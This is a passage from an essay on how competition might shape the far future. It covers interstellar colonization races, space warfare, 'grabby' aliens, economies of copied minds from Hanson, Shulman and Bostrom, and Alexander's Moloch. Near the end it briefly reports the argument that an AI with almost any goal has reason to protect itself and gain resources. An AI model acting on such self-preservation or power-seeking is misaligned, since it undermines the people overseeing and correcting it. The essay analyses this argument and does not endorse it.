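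He was also unsure how much anyone could do about it. If competition shapes history as strongly as the forecast assumes, deliberate efforts to change its course may have little effect. Promoting a world government could lead to the tyranny that Caplan feared, and nobody has much control over whether future inventions favour defence. He was more hopeful about helping states make agreements they can trust, since this would also reduce the risk of war.

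## 2008 to 2026: how much a colonization race would leave over

If the most eager settlers take whatever nobody owns yet, the loss depends on how large their advantage is and how much they use up in winning. Hanson's 1998 model gives the speed of the colonization front but estimates neither quantity. Later writers varied its assumptions, and several of their changes leave considerably more for people who want something other than expansion.

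### Life at the frontier

Hanson returned to the subject in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a chapter about how people's descendants might live in a million years. "Hardscrapple" refers to a tough life without luxuries. He gave his assumptions at least a 5 per cent chance of fitting at least 5 per cent of those descendants, and thought that would be very good for a forecast that far ahead.

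In the chapter, the outcome depends on how much people coordinate during what Hanson called a crucial era, which begins when competitive interstellar colonization first becomes possible. While the economy near Earth is growing and innovating quickly, later, better-equipped ships can overrun any colonists who break the rules. As growth slows, this threat weakens, and colonists who get far enough ahead are out of reach, like the "sooners" of 1998.

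As an extreme alternative, Hanson described a strong central government that would keep all colonists to nearly the same personality for a million years, with each colonist working to prevent deviations in neighbours, descendants and future selves. This resembles Bostrom's proposal to give every colonist a basic desire to obey a singleton's laws. Hanson's argument adds that the arrangement must be in place before the first rule-breakers escape.

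Without it, Hanson expected frontier life to be about as hard as life has been for most wild animals and most people through history. Colonists would spend few resources on luxuries when those resources could speed up their growth or travel. He declined to guess what art or kinds of minds they would have, but thought they could still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in their lives. This forecast is much milder than Bostrom's scenarios. Hanson said he was neither praising this world nor warning against it, because his reaction would depend on the realistic alternatives.

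The chapter also revised the account of what happens behind the front. In the 1998 version, stragglers kept chasing the leaders and left empty oases behind them. Hanson now thought that a lineage could stay competitive while occasionally leaving a few colonists behind for good, and that these colonists could develop the deserted oases around them. He assumed that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would take more resources than the oasis was worth, so the colonists could stay indefinitely and the region would become "lively and full".

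Competition at the colonization front selects only weakly against leaving settlers behind. Hanson concluded that the settlers' behaviour might be somewhat arbitrary and hard to predict from the race. Most of the colonized universe lies behind the front, so most of its inhabitants might have values shaped little by selection for speed. Hanson noted that local selection would eventually favour some kinds of settler over others, but he did not analyse it.

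### The cost of spending on other things

The invented numbers from the 1998 example can illustrate how much a lineage loses by caring about something besides colonization. In that example, the fastest colonists launch 20 seeds at a time on flights of 30 light-years. Suppose another lineage devotes half of its resources to other ends at each launch. Its best strategy is to wait until it has 40 units of resources, spend 20 on whatever it values, and launch 20 seeds over the same distance. It differs from the fastest colonists only in staying longer before each launch.

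| Share spent on other ends | Stay at the oasis (years) | Average speed (fraction of light speed) | Speed lost | Light-years behind after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 0.3441 | – | – |
| 1% | 27.3 | 0.3437 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 50% | 34.2 | 0.318 | 7.5% | 258 |
| 90% | 58.6 | 0.253 | 26% | 911 |

A lineage that gives up half of its resources spreads only 7.5 per cent more slowly, because resources grow quickly and a short delay is enough to replace what it gave up. But the first seed to land at a star keeps it. After 10,000 years, the slower lineage is more than eight flights behind one that gave up nothing, and every good oasis ahead of it may already be taken. If the two start from neighbouring stars, the faster lineage eventually surrounds the slower one and takes everything beyond.

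Even the lineage that spends 1 per cent falls a full flight behind after about 83,000 years, well before the front crosses the Milky Way, which takes about 290,000 years. If the race lasts long enough, the slower lineage runs out of free stars, and the size of its handicap affects only how soon that happens.

The figures also assume that every seed flies at half the speed of light. Suppose instead that colonists can build faster seeds, that the resources a seed requires rise in proportion to its total energy, including kinetic energy, and that flying faster adds no danger. The fastest lineage then uses seeds that travel at about 0.87 of light speed, and its front advances at 0.446 of light speed. The lineage that puts half its resources into other things advances at 0.396, which is 11 per cent slower instead of 7.5. The gap widens because flights take less time, so the extra years at the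 oasis make up more of each generation.

### Waiting until the race is over

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that people who want good lives don't have to accept this disadvantage during the race. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy and interesting lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. They are power-maximizers, agents that want growth and resources for their own sake. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could race at almost full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then use what they had gained to create good lives.

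During the race, their only extra burden would be the instructions to do this later. A self-copying probe already needs software, star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge, to which the instructions might add one part in a billion. Because most of the probe's mass would be engines, fuel and machinery, Shulman guessed that the extra data might slow it by only one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year. Variation in the distances between stars, or a chance collision, would affect the race far more.

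In an infinite universe, even this handicap would eventually decide the race. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away faster than any probe can follow, so the race has to end. Shulman thought it would end before selection could turn such a tiny difference into a large one. Like Bostrom, he expected copying errors to be rare.

Hanson accepted that patient colonists who controlled a large fraction of the initial frontier could keep a large fraction of whatever resources remained at the end, but he said this would require a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. This is a good answer if the designers can specify what they want before launch and the specification survives. Otherwise, a probe that has raced for billions of years may have no reason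 to stop.

Another reader asked whether the probes might be sentient. If each probe that ran out of energy experienced something like starvation, the race could involve a lot of suffering before any of the good lives began. Shulman replied that probes would devote little of their mass to computation, so the lives created afterwards would probably outweigh theirs.

Shulman's argument is mainly about who ends up with the resources. By itself it does not rule out waste, since the Eudaimonians would burn as much as they needed to keep up. He expected them to burn less as the race went on, because someone who settles one of the last free galaxies has nowhere further to go and so no reason to use it as fuel.

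### Fewer generations and longer flights

Hanson's selection effect needs many generations. A lineage that stopped every 30 light-years would go through more than 3,300 generations while crossing the Milky Way. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) argued that colonists could skip nearly all of these stops by launching probes directly at every galaxy they could ever reach.

They worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and tried to use only technology that known physics allows. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years and build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun from it. Launchers then use the collected energy to fire probes, each carrying a 30-gram payload that can copy itself on arrival. About 760 million galaxies are within reach at 80 per cent of light speed, and more than 4 billion at 99 per cent. Sending two probes to each of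 the 760 million would require about six hours of the Sun's output. A payload of 500 tons, their upper limit, would raise that to 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic scale.

On arrival, each probe would build a similar launcher and send copies to the stars of its new galaxy. Two or three generations of probes would reach nearly every star. Armstrong and Sandberg replied to Hanson that colonies so few steps from their origin would have little chance to evolve towards wasteful haste, and that the project would be easier to control from the centre.

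Longer flights also make the delay in the worked example matter less. The lineage that spends half its resources on other things leaves seven years late, which adds less than a thousandth of 1 per cent to the duration of a million-light-year journey at 80 per cent of light speed. Colonists could stay a long time at each stop before their average speed fell noticeably.

But having few generations protects against gradual change in values much better than against a race among people whose values already differ. If a thousand groups launch at once, and some care only about speed, the fastest can claim a galaxy in a single flight, even if the others arrive only seven years later. Armstrong and Sandberg's reply therefore works best when a civilization settles its differences before it launches anything.

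The plan is also sensitive to dust. At 99 per cent of light speed, hitting a particle of about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that about 31 probes would have to set out for one to survive the longest journey. This number grows exponentially with the density of dust, like the mortality factor in Hanson's model. If there were ten times as many dangerous particles, about 700 trillion probes would be needed, so colonists would have to make shorter flights with more stops. Colonization might then take the many generations that Hanson assumed.

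### The price of extra speed

Whether racers burn most of what they find depends on what they gain from it. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considered the most favourable case, in which a civilization can turn matter entirely into energy. Suppose it owns a mass R, makes a fraction f of it into probes and uses the rest to launch them. An object of mass m moving at speed v has energy of motion (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Setting this equal to the energy available gives

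(γ − 1) f R c² = (1 − f) R c², so γ = 1/f and v = c√(1 − f²).

The table applies this formula to a journey of a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of the universe and the cost of slowing down.

| Share of resources burned | Speed (fraction of light speed) | Years behind a light signal on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.866 | 155 million |
| 90% | 0.995 | 5 million |
| 99% | 0.99995 | 50,000 |
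| 99.9% | 0.9999995 | 500 |

Burning 99 per cent of the mass instead of 90 per cent leaves a tenth as much for probes and shortens the journey by about half of 1 per cent. High speeds require even more mass at launch if the probe brakes with a rocket, because it has to carry the braking fuel all the way. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion rocket that can stop a 30-gram payload weighs about 14 tonnes at launch if the payload is travelling at 80 per cent of light speed, and more than a billion tonnes if it is travelling at 99 per cent.

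These drawbacks limit what a racer gains by hurrying, but there is still a reason to hurry, since a racer who arrives 500 years after a light signal beats one who arrives 50,000 years after it. Sandberg found that if two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the richer one can win everything by sending the same probes to the same places and using its extra wealth to make them slightly faster. In this model, starting wealth matters more than the desire to expand, which is encouraging if people with good values begin with most of the resources.

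Wealth gathered on the way can matter too. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources heads straight for a destination 200 light-years away at 0.83 of light speed and arrives after 240 years. Its rival can reach only 0.55 of light speed and would need 361 years. If the rival first collects resources from nearby stars, it can arrive after 214 years, but it would lose the race if it collected for less than 7 years or more than 40. The first group could also have collected resources first, so Sandberg called its choice a major strategic mistake.

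Dust, radiation and heat eventually limit how fast probes can travel. Once both sides reach that limit, burning more fuel gains nothing, and a side can improve its chances only by sending more probes, which Sandberg compared to lottery tickets. Except when racers send extra probes this way or take very dangerous routes, he expected the fuel for even the fastest feasible expansion to be a tiny part of what the colonists would gain. The volume they have to harvest for fuel grows in proportion to γ, so its radius grows only as the cube root of γ. Raising γ to 100 million would multiply the radius by 464, and the initial radius fits within a single solar system.

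People who expect more waste focus on the lottery tickets. In one toy model from an online debate, two players each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second galaxy. Each wins a share of it equal to their share of the total spending. If both want to end up with as much as possible, each does best by spending half of what they own, so together they use up half of the first galaxy and split the second equally.

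A player who places no value on savings would spend everything. The other player's best response is then to spend about 41 per cent of their half, which wins only 29 per cent of the new galaxy. However, the model assumes that more spending always wins a larger share, which may not be true given Sandberg's speed limits. This assumption is more plausible for fleets of probes over short distances than for single flights across the universe.

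Sandberg warned that an unregulated race could still be harmful even if it wasted little on fuel. Computation takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is still cooling, so a civilization could do far more computation with the same matter by waiting. He cited an estimate that using resources too early could reduce what they yield by a factor of 10³⁰. A race might cause this kind of loss if, for example, colonists used up their stars quickly because they expected others to take them.

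### Defence and attack in space

Shulman's strategy works only if settlers can keep what they reach. If power-maximizers could seize a developed galaxy, the Eudaimonians would have to keep devoting resources to weapons after the race ended. Hanson's account of settlers depends on the same assumption, and so does Sandberg's analysis, which assumes that claimed resources cannot be taken. Sandberg justified this by noting that defenders who can turn matter into energy could destroy their own resources before an invader took them. An invader who wanted resources would then have used some up in the attack and gained none.

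Physics gives defenders other advantages. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes an argument that invasion ships have to slow down at their destination. They can't count on friendly equipment there to help, so they must carry their own braking fuel, which the attacker must also accelerate.

Weapons that don't need to stop have other weaknesses. A laser fired from the Andromeda galaxy would take about 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way, and the attackers would have aimed it using light that was already 2.5 million years old. The laser could hit a star, whose path is predictable, but would probably miss a habitat that changed course at random. A missile could correct its aim as it approached. But at 90 per cent of light speed, it would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch, giving the defenders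 time to push it off course.

All of this favours prepared defenders who have spread out and keep moving. A civilization on one planet has none of these advantages. Hanson himself also thought that long-distance weapons might need few enough resources to make destroying an oasis practical, even where nobody would gain by capturing it.

*Colder War*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, argues instead that deterrence would fail in space. It contrasts nuclear weapons with earlier warfare, in which fortifications could hold and an enemy's mobilization was visible weeks or months in advance. This concern matters most within one solar system, where distances are short and colonies are few. The calculations that favour defence are mostly about wars between galaxies.

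In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, published in Nautilus, the philosopher Émile Torres used ideas from evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that spreading through the universe could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replied that Torres's picture of a war of all against all was largely flawed. It agreed that planners should consider the risk of vast suffering in space, but warned of a real danger that such arguments would delay or prevent human flourishing there.

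In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith said that people often told him they were confident defence would be easier than attack in space, and that their confidence surprised him. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader roughly estimated an 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage in most respects, and concluded that leaving power-maximizers completely unrestrained would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value.

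The estimate treats the outcome as all or nothing. Power-maximizers take everything if attack is easier and almost nothing if defence is. But defences don't protect unclaimed galaxies. If the race for those cost another 10 per cent of the value in the worlds where defence wins, the expected loss would rise to 28 per cent:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 28%.

The same reader conceded that a rush to launch probes might disadvantage people who wanted time to reflect. The reader also thought serious precautions would be needed if attack had the advantage over defence, or if nobody yet knew which did. The 20 per cent is therefore an estimate of how much would be lost by doing nothing, which the reader did not recommend.

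### What became of the predictions about aliens

In 1998 Hanson explained the Great Silence by a colonization wave that passed through this region long ago. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gave a different explanation. It models "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control and lose them only to one another.

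The model starts from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early. If life must pass through several very unlikely steps to produce a civilization, the chance that it has done so by time t grows as tⁿ, where n depends on the number of steps. With n = 6, the model's middle estimate, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Most civilizations should therefore appear very late, around small stars that last far longer than the Sun. Grabby civilizations would explain humanity's early appearance. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilization can arise in empty space, so anyone who finds the sky empty must have appeared before then.

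Hanson and colleagues estimated that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. They argued that nobody on Earth sees these civilizations because they expand so fast. If one started a billion light-years away and expanded at half the speed of light, people here could watch it approach for a billion years. At 90 per cent of light speed, its first light would arrive only about 110 million years before its colonists did. At that speed, the wave has already reached most of the places from which it would be visible. Hanson and colleagues concluded that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

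The new model drops almost all of the original explanation for the silence, including the missing resources and the abandoned launchers. The region around Earth is quiet because no colonists have come yet, the simpler view that Hanson admitted in 1998 he could not exclude. The model keeps the distant wall of fresh colonization, although it is probably moving too fast for anyone to see it before it arrives. It also keeps the picture of colonists who stop, grow and move on, and the argument that competition favours those who expand.

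If the 2021 estimates are right, they also imply that a race would involve less selection. A front can average more than half the speed of light only if its colonists fly very fast and their stops are short compared with their flights. Long flights reduce the relative disadvantage of using resources for other things, as the worked example showed. The race would also end sooner, because Hanson and colleagues expected humanity's descendants to meet another civilization within about 200 million to 2 billion years. They expected each civilization to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the upper figure is less than 1 per cent of the 4 billion that Armstrong and Sandberg thought reachable.

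These conclusions depend on expansion being visible. Hanson and colleagues acknowledged that the changes might be too subtle for astronomers to have noticed. In that case, nothing about the speed of expansion could be inferred from the empty sky, and astronomers might look for faint circular borders instead. Armstrong and Sandberg had argued that taking over the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly.

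*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) develops this objection. If machines expand without capturing the light of whole galaxies, the lack of a visible frontier is weak evidence that nothing is expanding. The paper recommends searching for small traces as well as vast structures, and mentions a proposal to look for alien artefacts in photographs of the Moon.

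## 2009 to 2016: forecasts of economies run by copied minds

Selection among minds that run as software could act much sooner than selection in a colonization race, which would last for millions of years. Between 2009 and 2016, Hanson, Shulman and Bostrom worked out what wages, population and daily life might be like in an economy of uploads, which they usually called emulations or "ems".

### The present as an exception

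Hanson's 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time* describes the present as a brief interval between two long periods of poverty. Our ancestors lived near subsistence, and Hanson expected most of our distant descendants to do the same if they are free to have as many children as they like. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, but Hanson estimated that only about 10⁷⁰ atoms would be available in our galaxy by then. He concluded that economic growth must slow, and that groups with large families, such as the Hutterites, will eventually grow faster than the economy unless strong central controls prevent it.

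The arithmetic shows only that income can't keep doubling. The forecast of a return to subsistence, like the earlier forecasts, depends on the assumption that reproduction will be unrestricted. One reader of the essay doubted this and expected whoever is in charge to restrict reproduction where it causes problems.

Hanson called the present a dreamtime because he thought people now act on false beliefs and non-adaptive values more than people in any other era, since wealth protects them from the consequences. His examples included education that doesn't make people more productive and the choice to have far fewer children than parents could afford. This is close to Bostrom's claim that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, but Hanson grouped the beliefs and the values together as "delusions". The word fits the values poorly, because a wish to have two children and spend the rest of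 one's money on music can't be false the way a belief can, even if it leads to few descendants.

The essay also states, without argument, that the poor descendants will be "basically happy". Hanson added that they may remember our era for a few choices about global coordination that permanently changed their options. He imagined them writing tragedies about people who foresaw the "slow stable adaptive eons" ahead and failed to prevent them.

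### Copies that accept deletion

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered how competition would affect an upload's wish to stay alive. He defined a superorganism as a group of related uploads willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, and argued that such groups would dominate an unregulated market.

Superorganisms would have an advantage because people work much better at some times than at others. Suppose an upload works eight hours a day at an average of 60 per cent of her best, and rests for the other sixteen. A day of computer time yields 4.8 hours' worth of her best work. An employer could instead save her mind at its peak, start a fresh copy every hour and delete it when the hour ends. The same computer time would yield 24 hours of her best work, five times as much. These numbers are invented, but Shulman also expected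 the gain to be severalfold for short tasks. Superorganisms could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best as a template and delete the rest. In a market where wages barely cover the rent on a computer, uploads who refused such treatment might not be able to afford to exist.

Biologists explain self-sacrifice among relatives with a rule that W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. A gene for helping relatives can spread if

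r × b > c,

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r measures how closely they are related. For full siblings r is one half, so the relative must gain more than twice what the helper loses. For copies of one upload r is 1, and a sacrifice pays whenever the group gains more than the individual loses. The replicator in this case is the saved file from which the copies come. A running copy resembles a skin cell, which leaves no lasting descendants of its own but helps the body that carries the same genes.

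Sharing all their "genes" does not by itself make copies generous to each other. If the original cares only about her own survival, each copy will care only about its own and resist deletion. Selection may then favour other lineages, but it gives these copies no reason to cooperate. A reader of Hanson's blog similarly argued that uploads who all believed that the individual matters most would gain little from sharing that value.

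Shulman therefore looked for people whose existing views would lead them to accept deletion. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with a similar view might accept deletion as calmly as the uploads in Hanson's 1994 article. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even an upload who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to encourage loyalty among them. If she is about to split into two people and cares equally about both, she will want them to care equally about each other.

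Copies also change as they gain experience, so a group that starts with the same values may not keep them. In Shulman's scheme, the members agree to be deleted before their values can diverge, and fresh copies from the saved file replace them.

### What loyal copies could coordinate

Shulman describes a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, while a superorganism could treat the loss as routine and replace its members as it built new computers. If its numbers doubled every three weeks, it would recover in about ten weeks. Deterrence that works on people might therefore fail against such a group.

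The same loyalty could make peace easier. Two states that distrust each other could form joint inspection teams from copies loyal to each side. After an inspection, the teams would revert to an earlier saved state, so they could not take military secrets home. This would ease the problem of secrecy that Assadi later described. Shulman thought that many superorganisms might eventually combine into a singleton in this way. He concluded that superorganisms would reduce the danger of unrestrained competition but increase the danger of a world authority with bad values. Because selection might make uploads inhuman before they united, he recommended choosing the first ones very carefully.

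Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that property rights, contracts and trade could supply most of the same gains. Before being copied, an upload can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for itself. This requires uploads to accept such terms peacefully, but not to be devoted to a group. Hanson also pointed out that values are usually more unified within a team or firm than within a nation. Copies with different jobs learn different things, and it may be impossible to merge what they learn into one mind, so a group that keeps resetting its members to a single template would innovate less. He expected organizations of uploads to be somewhat larger than today's organizations, but saw no reason for them to encompass the world.

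On both accounts, an individual copy may have a short life. Hanson and Shulman disagreed about how far loyalty would extend, and therefore about whether competition would tend to end itself. Hanson's evidence comes from organisms and institutions that could not inspect or reset their members, so it is weaker against Shulman's proposal than against ordinary hopes for unity. But Hanson's objection about specialized knowledge applies to any group that relies on resetting.

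### Wages and population in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom drew on both in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Chapter 11 considers a world in which several powers have advanced machine intelligence and none controls the rest. *Superintelligence 17*, from the book's online reading guide, lists the assumptions of his economic scenario: cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, governments regulate little, and the law protects property well.

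Wages then fall to roughly the cost of running a machine, which may be less than a human needs to live on. Bostrom compared human workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors replaced them. Their number later recovered to almost 10 million, mainly because richer Americans enjoyed riding. Wealthy people might similarly pay extra for human artists or athletes.

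Humans also differ from horses in owning capital. Owners of capital have long received about 30 per cent of total income, and in this scenario they would receive nearly all of it. People with shares or funded pensions could become extremely rich without working. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in the guide, was more optimistic about wages because he expected smart machines always to complement human labour. He thought, for example, that rich people would employ others as companions and motivators. According to the guide, that view becomes hard to sustain once a machine can do everything a human can.

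Bostrom added property rights to the Malthusian argument of 2004. Suppose two clans of uploads start at subsistence with equal numbers, and each clan's income doubles every year. One clan makes as many copies as it can support, so its members stay poor. The other doubles its numbers only every two years. After ten years its income has grown 1,024-fold and its numbers 32-fold, so its average member is 32 times richer than at the start. Property rights can protect a clan that limits its copying, provided that parents must support their own copies. But by then 97 per cent of uploads belong to the poor clan. A government that taxed the richer clan to support every new copy would push both towards subsistence.

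Bostrom doubted that legal freedom would make much difference to the poor. A free worker on a subsistence wage spends everything on necessities, and a slave's owner pays for the same necessities. Even if a law raised wages, investors could copy workers who wanted to hand the surplus back. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* called this idea fanciful, since workers near subsistence have almost nothing to donate. The commenter also objected that poverty is not like slavery, and that poor uploads need never be hungry, cold or sick.

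### Whether the most efficient work would be enjoyable

The 2004 paper did not settle how the workers would feel. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from the chapter, Bostrom (2014) argued that people cannot answer this by imagining themselves in the same job. Employers could adjust an upload's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, so they would choose whatever mood made the upload most productive.

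Present happiness gives some grounds for optimism. In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. If moderate happiness has helped people in most times and occupations, it might help uploads too. But Bostrom warned that a mood that suited hunter-gatherers might not suit software. Cheerfulness may also have evolved partly to signal good health and good allies, and it could lose its value if nobody needed that signal.

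Bostrom described two extremes. If joyful eagerness is best for most jobs, uploads might live in near-paradise, with fairly cheap virtual palaces and beaches. If anxious concentration is best, they might endure decades of effort so painful that they wished they had never existed. He did not say which was more likely. He wanted somebody to keep the power to intervene, and thought uploads should perhaps have a way to end their lives if life became unbearable.

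This danger is more serious than the one in Bostrom's 2004 paper, which described a future of repetitive work as radically impoverished. A future with no music or friendship lacks much that is good, but a future full of suffering could be worse than an empty one. Bostrom was also less definite about repetitive work than before, writing that it might seem abhorrent, worthless or merely impoverished, depending on one's theory of value.

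Bostrom repeated the scenario of the unconscious outsourcers almost unchanged, and now called its end point a "Disneyland without children". But the scenario no longer depended on uploads, since engineers might build unconscious AI directly. He also suggested that pleasure and pain could disappear even if consciousness survived, because an artificial agent might work better from an explicit statement of its goals. He gave a new reason why play might disappear too. Young animals play mainly to practise skills, and an upload copied from a trained adult would already have them.

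Bostrom asked in 2004 whether people should create a singleton to prevent these outcomes, but in the 2014 book he paid more attention to how a competitive world might become a singleton anyway. One power might gain a decisive lead in a second technological breakthrough, or groups of loyal copies like those Shulman described might grow without the internal conflicts that limit human organizations.

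### *The Age of Em*

Hanson published a detailed forecast, *The Age of Em*, in 2016. It describes a new era, following those of foragers, farmers and industry, that begins when brain emulations ("ems") become cheap, perhaps within the next century or so. *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Baum, 2017) identified the book's core method as applying current social science to this scenario. Hanson assumed one large technological change and used standard results about cities, wages or teams to work out its consequences. The method is most reliable while ems remain psychologically close to the humans whom social scientists have studied.

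In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans. They would typically run at about 1,000 times human speed and earn barely enough to cover the cost of existing. They would live in a few very dense cities and work mostly in virtual reality. Employers would often copy whole teams together. Most ems would be near the age of peak productivity, which Hanson put at 50 or more years of experienced life. Many would be "spurs", copies that end or retire after a few hours.

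As in 1994, Hanson expected humans to retire and collectively grow richer. Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), thought Hanson had made this sound more alarming than it was. Hanson wrote of robots dominating the world, but Caplan replied that they would dominate humans no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. This is a fair reply about the people who own the shares, but it doesn't address how the far more numerous ems would fare.

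Ems would work most of the time, but wages that count as near subsistence by modern standards could leave them very different amounts of leisure. If an em must pay for computing every hour but earns money only while working, a wage 1 per cent above the hourly cost of running her lets her take about 14 minutes off in every 24 hours. At 50 per cent above, she could take eight hours off, including sleep.

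Spurs also make leisure harder to measure. Suppose an em rests for 12 hours and then makes 100 spurs, each of which works for two hours and then ends. Work takes up 200 of the 212 hours lived, or 94 per cent, yet every spur remembers resting for half a day before starting work. Bostrom described a similar worker, who remembers a restorative holiday and a good night's sleep and is not much troubled that he will cease to exist when the working day ends. These workers may seem well off to someone who judges lives by their memories, even though almost all the hours lived are spent working.

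Hanson expected ems to keep human feelings, since each is a copy of a person's brain. Competition would favor some human personalities over others, so ems might be unusually hardworking, but they could still feel enjoyment and pride. This forecast depends on minds remaining hard to redesign. *Book review* (2016), on the website Bayesian Investor, listed among Hanson's most uncertain assumptions those about how hard human-level intelligence is to understand. If engineers learned to redesign an em's mind, they could remove any feelings that did not help it work, and Hanson's forecast would begin to resemble Bostrom's.

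Scott Alexander reviewed Hanson's *The Age of Em* in *Book Review* (2016). Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander accepted nearly all the claims within the book's main focus and disagreed on two side issues. One was how likely the whole scenario is, a question on which Hanson claimed less expertise. The book is therefore best read as a forecast of what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change.

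### Two verdicts on the same mechanism

Hanson and Bostrom agreed that unrestricted copying would bring wages near subsistence, that employers would copy people who accepted the terms, and that many minds would live short lives devoted to work. They disagreed on other points partly because they were describing different periods. Hanson's book covers an era of recognizably human ems. Bostrom expected that era to be very short and worried most about the artificial minds that would follow it.

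Hanson compared people who reject the em era to parents who disown a child. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, he advised such parents to study the child's life first, because the value it offends may be an opinion they could revise. Foragers often despised farming, and farmers despised industry. He suggested trying to see the em era as its residents would, and noted that it might contain far more creatures who consider their lives worth living. But if people still wanted to disown their descendants after that, he could not confidently say they were wrong.

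Bostrom thought people often put faith in evolution because they confuse whether a future would be fascinating to read about with whether it would be good to live in. He also saw no compelling reason to assume that competition would produce happy workers. He therefore wanted some way to change the outcome, whereas Hanson mainly wanted critics to examine it more closely before condemning it.

Hanson's advice is sound for ems, who would have lives and opinions to consider, but it doesn't help with a world of unconscious modules, where nobody has a point of view. Even among ems, selection would favour copies who approve of their conditions, as it would among the uploads in his 1994 article. His historical comparison is also less reassuring than it seems, given how badly early farmers fared in Assadi's account.

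People who agree about all the facts may still disagree about how many ems there should be. A trillion poor but contented ems might have more total happiness than a billion rich ones, and a life on a subsistence wage can be well worth living. Someone who cares most about total happiness could therefore prefer the larger population, while someone who shares Bostrom's view of a good life could prefer the smaller one.

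Hanson later came to worry more about weak selection than strong selection. His 2024 post *Dreamtime Drift* connected his 2009 essay with what he now called cultural drift. He wrote that cultural variety and selection pressures have recently fallen sharply while cultures change faster from within, so behaviour becomes less adaptive. Bostrom feared that competition would remove values people have good reason to keep, whereas Hanson worried that too little competition lets values drift away from what helps a culture survive. Hanson also admitted that in 2009 he had not thought much about "how hard and painful" a return to stronger selection might be. Descendants who have adapted to poverty may be happy, as the 2009 essay predicted, but the generations who live through the change may not be.

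### From uploads to machine learning

Nobody has uploaded a human brain, but machine learning has since produced systems that do much human work, and the economic argument applies to them with few changes. Shulman (2010), in the Oxford seminar *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, had already applied it to any cheaply copied software that could replace human workers. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, discussed the same danger for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human work. He acknowledged that most economists are optimistic because two centuries of automation had raised average wages.

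The forecasts about feelings are harder to apply to trained systems. Hanson could expect ems to enjoy things because they would be copies of people who do, and Bostrom could at least ask whether human happiness had proved useful at work. A trained system may have no feelings, or it may have feelings that suit its tasks in ways that surveys of humans would not reveal. If such systems have no feelings, the unconscious economy that Bostrom first imagined as the result of long outsourcing among uploads could exist from the start.

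The motives of AI systems are also less certain than those of uploads. An upload would keep her ambition and fear of death, and competition could select among such motives immediately. Boudry and Friederich report an argument by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun that AI systems have no reason to develop human-like drives for dominance, because natural selection did not produce them. One reply is that an agent with almost any goal, whatever the agent's origin, has reason to protect itself and gain resources. If that reply fails, any selfishness in an AI system would have to come from its training or from later competition among the systems that people copy.

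## 2014 to 2026: whether good values can compete

Hanson and Bostrom described particular settings, such as a race to colonize other stars or a market for copied workers. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that the same mechanism operates in ordinary economies and governments. When competition is intense enough, people who can gain an advantage by giving up something they value must give it up or lose to someone who does.

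Moloch was an ancient god whose worshippers supposedly sacrificed children in exchange for victory in war. Alexander took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for systems that persist even though everyone in them would prefer something else.

### What competition trades away

In one of Alexander's examples, a few rats arrive on an island full of food and spend much of their time making art. They breed until they number 10,000, the most the island can feed. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food. In each generation its members starve less often than the artists do, so eventually no artists are left. The population is still at its limit, and the survivors are as hungry as before.

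Alexander thought four things currently keep human societies from ending up like the rats:

- Resources are plentiful for now, so people can afford some inefficiency.
- Bodies have limits. A slave owner who starves his workers gets less work out of them.
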